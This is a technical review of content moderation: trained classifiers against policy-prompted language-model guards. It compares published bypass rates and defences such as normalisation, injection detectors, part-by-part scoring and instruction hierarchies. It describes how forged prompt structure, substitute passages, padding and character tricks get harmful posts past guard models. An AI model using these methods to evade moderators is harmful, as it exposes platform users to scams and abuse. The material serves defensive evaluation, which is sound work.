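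OpenAI's *Upgrading the Moderation API with our new multimodal moderation model* reports that omni-moderation scored 42% better than its predecessor on an internal test in 40 languages. That test did not measure the effect of padding. Yang and colleagues took their sentences from the same collection as Hayase and colleagues, and omni-moderation flagged 78% to 97% of the plain versions, depending on the category. The new model seems to miss less than the old one, but the comparison is rough because the two teams used different selections from the collection.

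Perspective has no successor. Jigsaw, the Google unit that runs it, cites falling demand for a standalone tool as one reason for the shutdown and offers no direct help with migration (*Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*). Some users are moving to language models. In the support thread *Discourse Google Perspective API*, a reply on behalf of Discourse, which makes forum software, says its customers already use a language-model feature that can do everything Perspective does and adapt to each community. Switching to a language model introduces the risk of prompt injection, which Perspective never had.

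Azure AI Content Safety replaces Azure Content Moderator, which Microsoft will retire on 15 March 2027. Amazon Comprehend's feature for checking prompts sent to language models is closed to new customers, but AWS's *Amazon Comprehend feature availability change* leaves other features unchanged, and AWS's *DetectToxicContent* still documents toxicity detection.

A service can also change without closing. When Gröndahl and colleagues repeated the 2017 misspelling tests on Perspective a year later, the score for one altered insult had risen from 0.20 to 0.94. That was an improvement, but a threshold that suited the old scores might not suit the new ones. OpenAI says in its current guide that it plans to keep upgrading the model and that custom thresholds may need recalibration. It also advises developers to treat the scores as signals for their own policy, not as an automatic decision to block.

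### When a classifier is still the right choice

The clearest reasons to use a trained classifier are cost and speed. The standard small version of BERT has about 110 million parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, while Llama Guard 3 8B has about 8 billion. Computing time per word grows roughly in proportion to that number, so a BERT classifier needs about a seventieth of the computation. It also doesn't have to process a written policy with every post. OpenAI's moderation endpoint is free, which may be enough to decide the choice for a small site.

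The other reason is its immunity to prompt injection. Padding can still lower the score, but it may do so only partly. If a post drops from 0.95 to 0.6, a platform that sends mid-range scores to human reviewers will still catch it. Switching to a language model doesn't guarantee fewer misses, as ShieldGemma's results in Kanwat's tests showed.

A classifier suits a site with many short posts and rules that rarely change. A tight character limit leaves little room for padding, although a few added words were enough to make some of the models above misclassify a post. A classifier works poorly on long posts and linked web pages unless the operator scores them in parts. It also works poorly for rules that depend on context or change every month, because each new rule needs new labelled examples.

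Operators with enough staff have good reason to run their own classifier instead of renting one. They can train it on posts from their own site and add examples of new kinds of padding as they appear, which customers of a fixed commercial service cannot do. They also don't depend on a vendor keeping its service open.

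## Choosing a language model with a written policy: what injected text does to its verdict

A trained classifier learns the rules it enforces only from labelled posts. A policy-prompted moderator is given the written rule in its prompt, so an operator can change what it enforces by editing a paragraph. But the same prompt also contains the post, which exposes the model to prompt injection.

### What a written policy adds

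OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) gives two examples of rules that suit this approach. A video-game forum might look for posts that discuss cheating, and a review site might look for reviews that seem fake. Neither is likely to have enough labelled posts to train a good classifier. The model returns its reasoning with its verdict, so the operator can see where it misread a rule. OpenAI recommends the model for harms that are new or changing, and for cases where a well-explained label matters more than a fast one.

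Mistral's *Introducing Shieldstral* (2026) describes a smaller model with the same aim. The operator writes a yes/no question, such as whether a post promotes violence against a protected group, and gets back a score to compare with a threshold. The model has 3 billion parameters and runs on one graphics card with 16 GB of memory.

Even guard models with built-in categories can accept new ones, though changing the prompt improved results only slightly in one test. In *Llama Guard*, Inan, Upasani and colleagues (2023) tested Meta's first guard model on OpenAI's published moderation test set. They used a measure that summarises precision and recall across all thresholds, where 1 is a perfect score. The model scored 0.837 with its own categories and 0.847 with OpenAI's. Adding descriptions and a few examples raised this to 0.872. OpenAI's own classifier, trained on similar data, scored 0.856.

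These models are also slow and expensive. OpenAI concedes in *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still beat them. Internally, the company runs small classifiers first, and a reasoning model reviews only the content they flag. If an operator copies this arrangement, a padded post that gets a low classifier score never reaches the reasoning model.

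OpenAI also reports a test in which an answer counted only if the model applied several policies correctly at once. The two sizes of gpt-oss-safeguard scored 46.3% and 43.6%, against about 32% for the general models they were built from. The company warns that the models' written reasoning can contain invented material, including rules that are not in the policy, so a plausible explanation is weak evidence that the model applied the rule.

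### Whether the model follows new rules

In *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*, Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026) gave 13 language models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Llama Guard, several versions of a safety policy. One version made any mention of self-harm acceptable and any mention of sexual content a violation. Another was stricter throughout. On texts in four languages, the models changed about 5% of their verdicts, although the new rules called for changing more than 15%.

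Removing the policy barely affected accuracy under the original rules, presumably because those rules matched what the models had already learned in training. The models did better with an absurd rule under which only ball sports were unsafe, though the Claude models still misjudged 15% to 35% of the texts that were harmful by ordinary standards. When the researchers kept the definitions but asked the models to sort texts into "A" and "B" without mentioning safety, more than twice as many verdicts changed, so the models could evidently apply the new rules but still fell back on the old ones when asked about safety.

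This matters most to a site whose rules depart from common safety norms. A support forum that permits frank discussion of self-harm could write a careful policy and still get verdicts that follow the rules of a general-purpose chatbot company. The vermin comment is an easier case, since most companies forbid that kind of comparison anyway.

Small changes in a policy's wording or layout can also alter the verdict on an unchanged post, according to *Case as Judge* (2026). A rewritten rule may therefore have too little effect on the posts it was meant for while changing the verdict on others. A platform can test this by collecting posts whose correct verdict differs under the old and new rules and counting how many verdicts change.

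### The makers' own warnings

Inan and colleagues warned that Llama Guard may be open to prompt injection but did not measure the risk. They hired outside testers, but the results they report from that testing are about people misusing the model as a chatbot.

OpenAI published results from a hijacking test in which the operator's message forbids the model to say "access granted" unless a secret condition is met, and a user's message tries to make it say so anyway. The 20-billion-parameter gpt-oss-safeguard scored 0.512, and the 120-billion-parameter version scored 0.728. The score appears to be the share of attempts resisted, which would mean the smaller model resisted about half of them.

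Both moderation models did worse than the general models they were built from, which scored 0.639 and 0.780. Training them to moderate seems to have made them easier to hijack, and OpenAI says it doesn't know why. OpenAI considers the result less important because it doesn't recommend letting end users interact with these models directly. But that offers little reassurance to a platform, because its end users write the posts that the model reads. The test measures how well a chatbot keeps a secret phrase, so 0.512 isn't a bypass rate for a moderator.

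### Commands and forged structure on five guard models

Kanwat measured bypass rates directly, using 600 harmful and 600 acceptable texts for each guard (200 of each for gpt-oss-safeguard, which cost money to run). The attacks left the harmful wording intact and used 52 kinds of forged structure against each guard. One kind, an imitation of the guard's own prompt, was fixed before the final test.

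| Guard model | Harmful texts missed, no attack | Acceptable texts wrongly flagged, no attack | Bypass rate, strongest command | Bypass rate, fixed forgery | Bypass rate, strongest forgery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shieldstral 3B | 50.0% | 6.7% | 7.0% | 71.7% | 99.2% |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 37.7% | 15.8% | 2.9% | 100% | 100% |
| ShieldGemma 2B | 72.0% | 2.8% | 20.2% | 73.6% | 100% |
| Qwen3Guard 0.6B | 10.7% | 27.8% | 0.7% | 81.7% | 93.4% |
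| gpt-oss-safeguard 20B | 43.5% | 12.0% | 6.2% | 71.7% | 100% |

The last column shows the best result from many tries, chosen after testing. This makes the attack look more effective, although a scam advertiser with dozens of attempts can choose in much the same way. For someone with a single attempt, the number of the 52 forgeries that worked matters more. On Llama Guard 3, 44 had a bypass rate above 50%, but on Qwen3Guard only 8 did.

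A guard's total misses under attack combine its ordinary misses with the harmful texts that bypass it because of the attack. If the texts a guard misses without an attack stay missed, commands would raise Qwen3Guard's total misses from 10.7% to about 11%, and ShieldGemma's from 72% to about 78%. Ordinary accuracy therefore matters far more than resistance to injection if attackers use only commands. Under the same assumption, all five guards would miss between 84% and 100% of harmful texts with the fixed forgery, and the more accurate guards would lose nearly all their advantage.

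A guard's accuracy also doesn't predict how well it will resist injected text. Llama Guard 3 had the second-lowest miss rate, but it was the only guard that the fixed forgery worked against every time.

Llama Guard 4 12B is newer and larger than the Llama Guard 3 1B in the table, but it did no better. In a small check, forged structure made it pass all 29 requests that it normally flagged. Kanwat reported the attack to the makers of all five guards in October 2026, and none had replied by the time the paper came out.

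These results come from one researcher, who tested fairly small models on short texts. Many of the texts were requests written to test chatbots, so the rates might be different for real posts.

### Grading the wrong passage

If forged structure works by making a guard judge a substitute passage instead of the post, the verdict should depend on that passage's content. Kanwat tested this by running 150 flagged requests through Shieldstral with 40 different substitutes. Shieldstral cleared 98% of the requests when the substitute scored below 0.1 on its own, and none when the substitute scored above 0.9.

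Most of the other guards showed the same pattern. With a harmful substitute, the strongest forgeries bypassed four of the five guards at most 13.6% of the time. In a smaller test of 30 requests on gpt-oss-safeguard, 93% got past the guard with a harmless substitute and none did with a harmful one.

The original text still has some effect on the verdict. In one test on Shieldstral, a substitute text that scored only 0.03 by itself got just a third of the harmful requests cleared, and the median score under attack was 0.71.

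ShieldGemma doesn't fit the explanation at all. One forgery got 83.3% of flagged texts past it with a harmless substitute and 84.3% with a harmful one, so the guard can hardly have been grading the substitute. Something about the forged text changed its verdict regardless of content. Llama Guard 3 fits only partly, because adding harmless text with no forgery was often enough to get past it. That rarely worked on Shieldstral (4.3%). Simple forgeries mostly failed against Qwen3Guard, and only a much fuller imitation of its own prompt worked.

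The evidence also comes almost entirely from comparing inputs with verdicts. Kanwat tried to trace the effect inside Shieldstral by copying internal signals from one run to another, but considers the result uninformative. The explanation fits Shieldstral and gpt-oss-safeguard well, but the cause in ShieldGemma is still unknown. Kanwat later used the explanation to guide an attempt to train a guard to judge everything it receives.

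Rewording the policy didn't protect Shieldstral, which had a median bypass rate of 99% across eight phrasings. Keeping the operator's question secret didn't protect the guard either, since an attacker who didn't know the question could still reach 100%.

### Harmless text and changes of style

Like trained classifiers, language models are vulnerable to padding. In *Know Thy Judge*, Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025) tested four guard models on 100 chatbot answers, half of them harmful. They added harmless text in two arrangements (A and B below) and, separately, a command to return a "safe" verdict. They also had a language model retell each answer as a story. The table gives the share of harmful answers each guard missed.

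| Guard model | Unchanged | Command | Harmless text A | Harmless text B | Retold as a story |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench judge 13B | 12% | 12% | 24% | 12% | 36% |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 50% | 50% | 28% | 90% | 70% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 4% | 6% | 8% | 28% | 2% |
| WildGuard | 2% | 2% | 100% | 100% | 12% |

WildGuard was the most accurate of the four guards on unchanged answers, but when harmless text was added, it labeled all 100 answers safe. The command had almost no effect on any guard, which matches what Kanwat found for most of the five guards.

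One arrangement of harmless text nearly doubled ShieldGemma's misses, and the other almost halved them. With 50 harmful answers, each answer is worth two percentage points, so small differences in the table mean little, but this one is too large to dismiss as noise. An operator who runs only one padding test can therefore get the wrong impression of a guard.

The HarmBench judge, a language model fine-tuned to grade chatbot answers, looks fairly resistant in the table, but its miss rate rose from 12% to 94% when Eiras and colleagues made the harmless text longer. This increase with length suggests dilution. WildGuard's collapse could be due to dilution or distraction, and the experiment can't distinguish between them.

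The story results are more worrying in one respect, because the rewriting model was not told to deceive the guards. Human annotators who saw only the rewritten answers gave almost exactly the same labels as the originals had received, yet the HarmBench judge missed three times as many harmful answers. Llama Guard 3 instead wrongly flagged 18% of acceptable stories, up from 12% before the rewrite. Rewriting answers as bullet points slightly improved the accuracy of all four guards. A platform for fiction should therefore test a guard on fiction rather than rely on its published accuracy.

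*EchoGram* (Underhill, 2025) reports that researchers at the security company HiddenLayer found meaningless strings that can flip guard models' verdicts in either direction.

### Current frontier models

Most of the models above are small enough to run on a single graphics card. There is some evidence that larger and newer models resist injected text better. *Same Attack, Different Judge* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared GPT-6 Astra, GPT-5.6 Sol and three versions of the Chinese model GLM with Jev, a commercial moderator that answers preset questions with probabilities and writes no text.

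With no attack, GPT-6 Astra missed 21 of 100 harmful requests of the kind people send to chatbots and wrongly flagged 15 of 100 acceptable requests that resembled them. GPT-5.6 Sol did about the same, and the GLM models were somewhat more accurate. The bypass rate on any of these models was at most 6% for commands and excuses, 9% for forged approvals, and 5% for long harmless padding.

Those rates are close to the noise, since the language models changed 4.0% to 8.6% of their decisions when the researchers sent the same text again with no attack. The padding result also deserves some caution, because Li and colleagues meant to compare borderline requests with clear-cut ones but later found that their selection hadn't separated the two.

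One added sentence worked much better, getting 56% of flagged requests past GPT-6 Astra and 9% past Jev. But it made each request milder, so a model that let the request through may well have been right. Published posts aren't ambiguous in this way, because readers see the harmful part whatever else the author added.

Phishing emails are a closer match to the scam advertisement, and the frontier models missed many of them even without an attack. GPT-6 Astra missed 36% and GPT-5.6 Sol missed 39%. The most effective forgery got GPT-6 Astra to pass 33% of the emails it had flagged, which brings its total misses to about 57%. The GLM models would miss less than a third under the same attack. Jev resisted every forged approval on the chatbot requests, but up to 29% of the phishing emails it normally flagged got past it. Llama Guard 3 8B had the worst result, a 62% bypass rate from one false sentence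 about the email's purpose.

Li and colleagues suggest that the difference comes from the task. A request for something forbidden contains a clear cue, whereas a phishing email requires the moderator to weigh the sender, links and tone together, and a forged verdict can change its decision. The exact figures are uncertain because there were only 100 emails, but an operator who reviews advertisements should give the phishing results more weight than the reassuring ones.

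*EvoHarmBench* (Jian, Cui and colleagues, 2026) used the most realistic posts of these tests. It started from 5,002 posts that had got past moderation on Chinese platforms and had a language model keep rewriting them in response to each moderator's verdicts. After twelve rounds, about 73% of the rewritten posts passed GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro with their meaning still recognisable. This isn't a bypass rate for added text, because the rewriting changes the harmful words themselves, as disguised spelling does. But it suggests that low bypass rates against fixed attacks would rise once an attacker can see verdicts and revise.

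Large models with similar accuracy can also differ greatly in how vulnerable they are to injected text. In *Whitewashing Hate, Smearing Harmless Content*, Lu, Liu and colleagues (2026) found that GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 were about equally accurate on one set of social media posts, but false feedback presented as a human reviewer's cut Gemini's accuracy by almost half and GPT-5.1's by a quarter.

The forged second passage is the most effective attack on guard models, but there seems to be no published test of it against a current frontier model. Kanwat notes that none of the forgeries in *Same Attack, Different Judge* gives the model a second passage to grade. The study also included no Claude or Gemini model. Its low bypass rates are fair evidence that a frontier model will resist plain commands, but an operator who wants to know how one handles forged structure will have to test it.

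## Filtering the input and scoring it in parts

An operator who can't retrain a moderator can still change the text it receives. The order of the steps matters because each one works on the output of the previous one. For example, an injection detector that looks for a familiar phrase will miss it if invisible characters break it up, so those characters need to be removed first. Each step also damages or flags some harmless posts, which is the main problem with injection detectors.

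### Normalising characters

Unicode, a standard for storing text on computers, assigns each character a number. Many characters with different numbers look alike, such as the Latin and Cyrillic versions of "a". Other characters have no width, so a reader can't see them. A word containing either kind looks normal to a person, but a model splits it into unfamiliar tokens and may not recognise it. *Normalisation* converts such text to a standard form before the moderator reads it.

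Shill and Nandi (2026), in *Attacking Only Half the Data*, measured how much cleaning up the text restores detectors' accuracy. They tested nine detectors of AI-written text, not moderators, but odd characters cause the same problem for both. Their clean-up deletes invisible characters, replaces 47 look-alikes, collapses repeated spaces and applies a standard Unicode conversion. Invisible characters had made one detector label 98.5% of human-written documents as AI-written. After the clean-up, the figure was 1.0%, the rate the researchers had set. With look-alikes, the detectors recovered 86% to 104% of their original detection rate.

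A longer list of look-alike characters isn't necessarily better. Unicode's full list replaced 98.0% of the substituted characters, compared with 61.8% for the short table, but it didn't restore detection. It also increased false positives on unaltered human text for four of the nine detectors, probably because it rewrites characters that belong in the text.

Deleting every invisible character also damages some legitimate text. *Reverse CAPTCHA* (2026) warns that some Indic scripts need invisible joiners to connect letters correctly, and many emoji depend on a joiner too. A platform with Hindi or Malayalam users should keep joiners where the surrounding script uses them.

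Operators who train their own classifier may want to leave the training data unnormalised. *DeBERTa-ConPara* (2026), another paper on AI-written text, found that normalising it removes the disguised examples the classifier would otherwise learn from. Its final classifier trains on raw text and normalises only the text it is given to classify.

The raw text is still worth keeping. *Unvalidated Trust* (2025) recommends comparing it with the normalised version, raising an alert if normalisation removed control or formatting characters, and logging what was removed. An English comment with forty invisible characters in it is odd, even if the visible text looks harmless.

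Normalisation undoes only changes to characters. It would not remove the full stop that Hosseini and colleagues put inside an insult in 2017, because a full stop is an ordinary character. It does not reverse synonym swaps either, and Shill and Nandi's clean-up restored none of the documents in which they had swapped words. It also leaves commands, padding and forged structure unchanged when they are typed in ordinary letters.

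### Hidden text, and what a reader sees

A linked web page or a formatted document can contain text that readers never see. Both the job applicants that Akdemir and Levy studied and the seller of military glasses hid their injections this way.

*Hidden-in-Plain-Text* (2026) studied systems that retrieve web pages and pass them to a language model. It reports that cleaning up the page code and Unicode makes the model follow fewer injected instructions, though the system may also lose text it needed. For a moderator, the lost text could be the part that breaks the rules, such as an image's written description, which most visitors don't see but a screen reader reads aloud to blind users.

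Exposing hidden text is therefore safer than deleting it. The software can give the moderator the version that visitors see, then score the hidden text separately. Hidden text alone is weak evidence of an attack, since ordinary pages hide menus and collapsed answers. Several hidden sentences addressed to an AI reviewer are much stronger evidence.

The mismatch also runs the other way in the reviews that Yang and colleagues built, where people saw a harmful message that the moderators mostly missed because the layout carried it. An operator could render each post as the app displays it and have a model read the picture. This would leave out text that visitors can't see and is an obvious thing to try against layout tricks, but it costs more than reading text. It also wouldn't stop an injection in plain view, and a troll may not care whether other users see the command.

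### Reading past the opening

Many guard models and injection detectors can read only about 512 tokens at a time, roughly 380 English words. Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2026) note in *Prompt Overflow* that the surrounding software either cuts off longer texts or splits them into pieces, and that judging the pieces separately can miss harm spread across them.

Cutting a post off at the limit is worse, because the platform then publishes the rest unread. An operator should find out the limit of every model in the chain and what happens to a post that exceeds it.

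A model that can fit the whole post in its context window may still miss the harmful part. *Evaluating the Sensitivity of LLMs to Harmful Contents in Long Input* (2025) kept the number of harmful sentences fixed and added harmless ones. On three datasets, Meta's LLaMA-3 found fewer of the harmful sentences as the text grew.

### Injection detectors

Most injection detectors are small BERT-type classifiers that estimate how likely a text is to contain an injection, so they share the strengths and weaknesses of other trained classifiers.

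Attackers can get past prompt injection detectors. Hackett, Birch and colleagues (2025), in *Bypassing LLM Guardrails*, tested six, including Microsoft's Azure Prompt Shield and Meta's Prompt Guard, by altering characters or replacing words. Some methods evaded some detectors 100% of the time. Normalising the text before it reaches the detector should undo some of the character changes but none of the word changes.

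Hackett and colleagues found that injections with altered characters got past the first version of ProtectAI's detector 77% of the time on average, and past the second only 20%. However, the second version's handling of harmless text makes the case for upgrading less clear.

Heimann, Taylor and Jacob (2026), in *Notwithstanding Anything to the Contrary, Ignore All Instructions*, ran eleven detectors on 683 commercial contracts and 510 contracts from a public collection. They split each contract into chunks and counted the contract as flagged if any chunk was flagged. The first version of ProtectAI's detector wrongly flagged 0.6% of the commercial contracts, and the second version wrongly flagged 60.6%.

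The eleven detectors wrongly flagged between 0% and 100% of the contracts. The detector with no wrong flags flagged almost nothing, including injections. For comparison, the researchers wrote five simple text patterns, which caught 22% of the injections and wrongly flagged at most 0.3% of the contracts. None of the eleven detectors beat those patterns on both measures.

Contracts are a hard case because they consist largely of instructions, but so do recipes and game guides, which people post often. The detectors seemed to react more to an instruction's wording than to what it would do. Adding one well-known phrase raised the average score by 0.46 to 0.90, on a scale from 0 to 1, for all eight detectors whose scores had room to rise.

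Dilution affects these detectors too. The first version of ProtectAI's detector recognised three of four conventionally worded injections when given them alone, but flagged only 2% of the contracts that contained those three.

Large language models did much better. Claude Opus 4.8 wrongly flagged none of the 1,193 contracts. The cheaper Claude Haiku 4.5 wrongly flagged 1.7% of one set and 5.0% of the other, and it also flagged 80% of contracts containing a harmless sentence addressed to a machine. When Heimann and colleagues had Opus check only Haiku's alarms, those wrong flags disappeared. The pair still caught 90% of the injections, at less than a sixth of the cost of using Opus on every contract. However, a language model that looks for injections has to read them, so it is exposed to them in a way that a small classifier is not.

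### Harmless posts that look like attacks

A forum about computer security will get more wrong flags from an injection detector than most sites. The detector that Shire and Kim (2026) trained in *PIDS-Bench* reached an F1 of 0.988 and wrongly flagged only 1.2% of ordinary harmless prompts. But it flagged 31% of a set of 872 harmless prompts, taken from public collections, that mentioned subjects such as security or system instructions.

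Raising the threshold doesn't solve this. In one training run, the detector was confidently wrong about roughly a third of its harmless test prompts on these subjects, scoring them 0.9 or higher. None of the thresholds Shire and Kim tried kept F1 at 0.95 or above while holding wrong flags on the public prompts to 10%. Training on more harmless examples almost eliminated the problem on prompts the researchers had written themselves, but much of it remained on the public ones.

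The same detector's false positive rate rose to 81% when the researchers wrapped harmless prompts on these subjects in data formatting, padded them or gave them an official-looking opening. One publicly available detector flagged all of them. These are stress tests, and ordinary traffic would give much lower rates, but the results are a warning to any site whose users paste in code or quote articles about prompt injection.

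Not every model overreacts like this. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) tested guard models on harmless prompts containing words typical of injections. ShieldGemma flagged none of them, while IBM's Granite flagged 1.8% of prompts with one such word and 10.6% of those with three. Guard models look for harm in general, which may make them less likely to flag harmless text just because it contains these words.

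A detector can also learn the wrong distinction. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) describes a detector trained on a single kind of text and then tested on realistic documents from elsewhere. The detector flagged essentially all of them, harmless or not, because it had learned to recognise unfamiliar subject matter.

*WAInjectBench* (2025) tested detectors meant to protect AI agents that browse the web. When several detectors ran together, their combined false-positive rate was nearly the sum of their separate rates, because each flagged different harmless texts. The paper also found that the detectors rely heavily on finding explicit instructions in the text, so adding more detectors will not help much against non-sequitur text.

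### Two filters for forged structure

Kanwat tried putting two filters in front of Shieldstral, neither of which needs training. The first, a pattern filter, flags any post containing a string from a fixed list of prompt labels and chat markers. The second cuts the post at those strings, has Shieldstral score each piece and the whole post, and keeps the highest score. The figures below include the posts that Shieldstral flags by itself.

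| | No filter | Pattern filter | Scoring the pieces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bypass rate, familiar forgeries | 87.9% | 0% | 0% |
| Bypass rate, unfamiliar forgeries | 75.0% | 23.2% | 23.4% |
| Harmless structured posts flagged | 5.8% | 58.6% | 9.8% |
| Harmless posts containing a harmless forgery flagged | 0.2% | 87.5% | 13.0% |

Nearly all the unfamiliar forgeries that still got through had non-English labels, while the list was in English. Kanwat points out that a longer list would catch them. The 23% therefore measures how well one list covered one set of attacks, and an adaptive attacker would look for whatever the next list lacks.

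The pattern filter itself flagged 54.8% of the harmless structured posts. Kanwat generated these posts, which included FAQs, forms and chat logs, from nine templates designed to contain label-like strings, so the rate for ordinary posts would be lower. Even so, a site that removed everything the filter flagged would lose many pasted interviews.

Scoring the pieces stops the same forgeries with far fewer wrong flags because it uses a suspicious string only as a place to cut. It flags the post only if a piece, or the whole post, looks harmful. This requires an extra run of the guard for every piece. Neither filter helps with harmful posts that Shieldstral misses without any attack, and the second filter can't separate padding that has no labels. Training the guard itself left fewer gaps than either filter.

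### Scoring the parts as well as the whole

The software can counter padding by splitting every post into sentences or paragraphs, whether or not the post contains labels. If the moderator scores each part and the platform acts on the highest score, harmless sentences no longer lower the score of a harmful one.

The whole post also needs a score, because sentences that could each pass alone may be threatening together. For example, a post's first sentence might give a woman's street and its last might suggest that somebody visit her tonight. Kanwat keeps the score of the whole for this reason, although it helps only if the guard recognises the combined threat.

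Scoring a post in more parts gives the moderator more chances to flag it wrongly. Suppose a post has 20 parts and the moderator wrongly flags 1% of harmless parts. If the errors are independent, the chance that it flags at least one part of a harmless post is 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18%. The true figure is probably lower because real errors tend to cluster (a post about pest control may set off the moderator several times). If errors were independent, holding wrong flags to 1% of harmless posts would require a rate of about 0.05% per part. That would take a much higher threshold, so the moderator would miss more harmful text.

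The threshold also has to suit short texts, so one chosen on whole posts can't simply be reused for sentences. When Heimann and colleagues ran detectors on fragments of harmless contracts, some flagged almost anything longer than about 20 tokens. Another detector's flag rate was 37 percentage points higher on 64-token fragments than on 96-token ones.

A *harm-weighted average* is a compromise between the plain average and the highest score. It gives each part a weight that rises steeply with its own score:

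S = Σᵢ wᵢsᵢ, where wᵢ = exp(τsᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(τsⱼ)

Here sᵢ is the score of part *i*, and the weights wᵢ add up to 1. The operator chooses τ. When τ is 0, every part counts equally and S is the plain average. As τ grows, S approaches the highest score. If one sentence scores 0.9 and nine harmless ones score 0.05 each, the plain average is 0.135, while the weighted average with τ = 10 is 0.90. With 1,000 harmless sentences instead of nine, the plain average falls to 0.05, but the weighted average is still 0.76.

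Bosco and Srinivasan (2026), in *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention*, tested this in an appendix. Their detector reads the internal signals of a chat model, Falcon-Mamba, and gives every token a harm score. The researchers added harmless sentences to harmful requests and compared the two ways of combining the token scores. With the plain average, the detector still worked after two added sentences, but it caught 81% of the requests after four, 30% after six and 6% after eight. The weighted average held through 256 added sentences, with a score of 57 against a threshold of 6. (These scores are not probabilities, so they can exceed 1 or fall below zero.)

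The comparison somewhat overstates the weighted average's advantage, because much of the plain average's failure came from a badly placed threshold. When Bosco and Srinivasan reset that threshold to allow 1% wrong flags, the plain average also caught every request with up to 256 sentences of padding. The average had levelled off near 0, and the new threshold was −18. The researchers still prefer the weighted version because a plain average depends on the padding's content.

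They call the weighted average unaffected by dilution "by construction", which is slightly too strong, since it falls from 0.90 to 0.76 in the toy example. In their experiment, the gap between harmful and harmless tokens was probably so wide that the fall was too small to notice. A moderation classifier with scores closer together might not do as well, and the experiment didn't include one. A large τ also brings back the problem of the 20 parts, because a single wrongly scored sentence can then get the whole post flagged.

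### What an alarm can justify

Suppose 100 of every 1,000,000 posts carry an injection. A detector with 90% recall and a 1% false positive rate catches 90 of them and also flags 9,999 of the 999,900 other posts. Of its 10,089 alarms, 90 (0.9%) are correct. The assumed injection rate is about twelve times the rate Khodayari and colleagues found on the open web.

Published detectors also raise mostly false alarms when attacks are rare. At 999 harmless inputs for every injection, the two neural detectors that Shire and Kim trained would be right in only 7.0% and 3.8% of their alarms. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) describes a detector that ranks an attacked run above a normal one 88% of the time, but it raised 12.2 false alerts for every true one when 2% of runs were attacked.

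An alarm that is wrong 99 times in 100 can justify a closer look that takes little effort, but not removing a post or penalising its author. People would need about 83 hours to review 10,000 posts at 30 seconds each, so a second model should check them first. Even the best model will leave some wrong alarms in place. Opus wrongly flagged none of 1,193 contracts, but its true wrong-flag rate could still be as high as about 0.25%, which would mean 2,500 wrong flags per million posts if it screened everything.

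The platform can shorten the list of alarms by ignoring those on posts that the moderator has flagged anyway, since any attack meant to get those posts approved has failed. For the rest, it makes sense to withdraw the automatic approval until the second check is finished. This does little harm to an advert, which can usually wait an hour. A comment in a live discussion can't wait that long, so it makes more sense to leave it up while the check runs, unless something else about it looks dangerous.

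The lack of an alarm justifies even less, because the detector in the example misses 10 of the 100 injections even before attackers adapt to it, and it doesn't check for non-sequitur text. A post that raises no alarm should go through the same moderation as it would without the detector.

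## Separating the policy from the post and training the model to judge all of it

Filters in front of a policy-prompted moderator don't fix its basic weakness, which is that the model receives the rules and the post as one text. An operator can try to separate the two in ways that range from adding a sentence to the prompt to retraining the model. How well any of these methods works depends on what the model has learned to do with the separation.

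### Warnings and fences

The easiest defence to add is a line in the policy telling the model to ignore any instructions in the post. *INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark for prompt injection against AI agents, calls this "instructional hardening". It works only if the model can detect an instruction and identify the post as its source. Forged structure gets around this defence because it need not contain an instruction and it obscures where the post ends. When Kanwat added such a warning to Shieldstral's policy, the bypass rate didn't change.

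A related method repeats the task after the untrusted text, so that the model reads the operator's words last. *Formalizing and Benchmarking Prompt Injection Attacks and Defenses* (2023) found that this cut GPT-4's score on a summarisation task from 0.38 to 0.24 even with no attack. GPT-4 is old, but the method also did poorly in a later test. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues used it to protect an AI agent. A standard set of attacks succeeded about 1% of the time, but attacks adapted to the defence succeeded more than 95% of the time.

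The operator can also mark the post's edges with labels or tags, called *delimiters*. The model then has to treat everything between them as material to judge, but the author of a post can type delimiters too. *Escaping* alters or removes anything in the post that looks like a delimiter, and *fencing* surrounds the post with a random string that the author can't guess.

Kanwat predicted that escaping would stop the forged labels that had got all 75 flagged requests past Shieldstral, but it hardly helped. Altering the brackets around labels left the bypass rate at 88%, removing the labels left it at 91%, and a random fence left it at 93%. The guard responded to forged labels in many styles, which may explain why altering the usual ones helped so little. The fence failed even though no author could have copied it, presumably because Shieldstral had never learned what such a fence means.

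Warnings and fences are easy to add and may stop a command that a troll has copied from somewhere, so there is little reason to leave them out, but using them is not a reason to trust the moderator's verdict.

### A privileged role for the rules

Some moderators put their rules in the system role, which gets its priority from training. Wallace, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *The Instruction Hierarchy*, trained a model to rank the operator's system message first, the user's message second, and text from web pages or other tools last.

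The model has to learn which lower-ranked instructions it may still follow. A car dealer's chatbot should agree to speak Spanish but not to sell a car for $1. Narrow tasks such as summarising and moderation are simpler, because no instruction in the text is legitimate. One training example asks for the main verbs in a text that is itself an order to the chatbot, and the correct answer lists that order's verbs. A moderator should likewise treat an order in a post as part of what it is judging.

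To make such examples, the researchers gave a model injected texts and an explicit warning to treat them as data. They discarded the cases where the injection still worked, removed the warning from the rest, and trained on those. The trained model, a version of GPT-3.5 Turbo, resisted attacks much better, including kinds it had not seen in training, though it sometimes refused harmless requests.

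They also advise developers not to paste outside text into the instructions. For a moderator, this means putting the policy in the system message and the post in a separate user message. This requires no training if the model already supports roles.

Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, state the ranking as a rule. Start with the set *B* of all possible responses and go through the roles from the highest down. If *C* is the set of responses that satisfy the next role's instructions, then

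B becomes B ∩ C if the two sets overlap, and otherwise stays as it was.

An instruction therefore counts only if the model can follow it without breaking a higher one. If the policy requires the correct verdict on the post, *B* contains only that verdict before the model reaches the post, so no command in the post can change it.

But the rule works only if the model correctly identifies which text is the post. Forged structure can change which text the model applies the operator's instruction to without overriding the instruction itself. This would explain why forged structure worked on gpt-oss-safeguard even though OpenAI had trained the model to follow the hierarchy.

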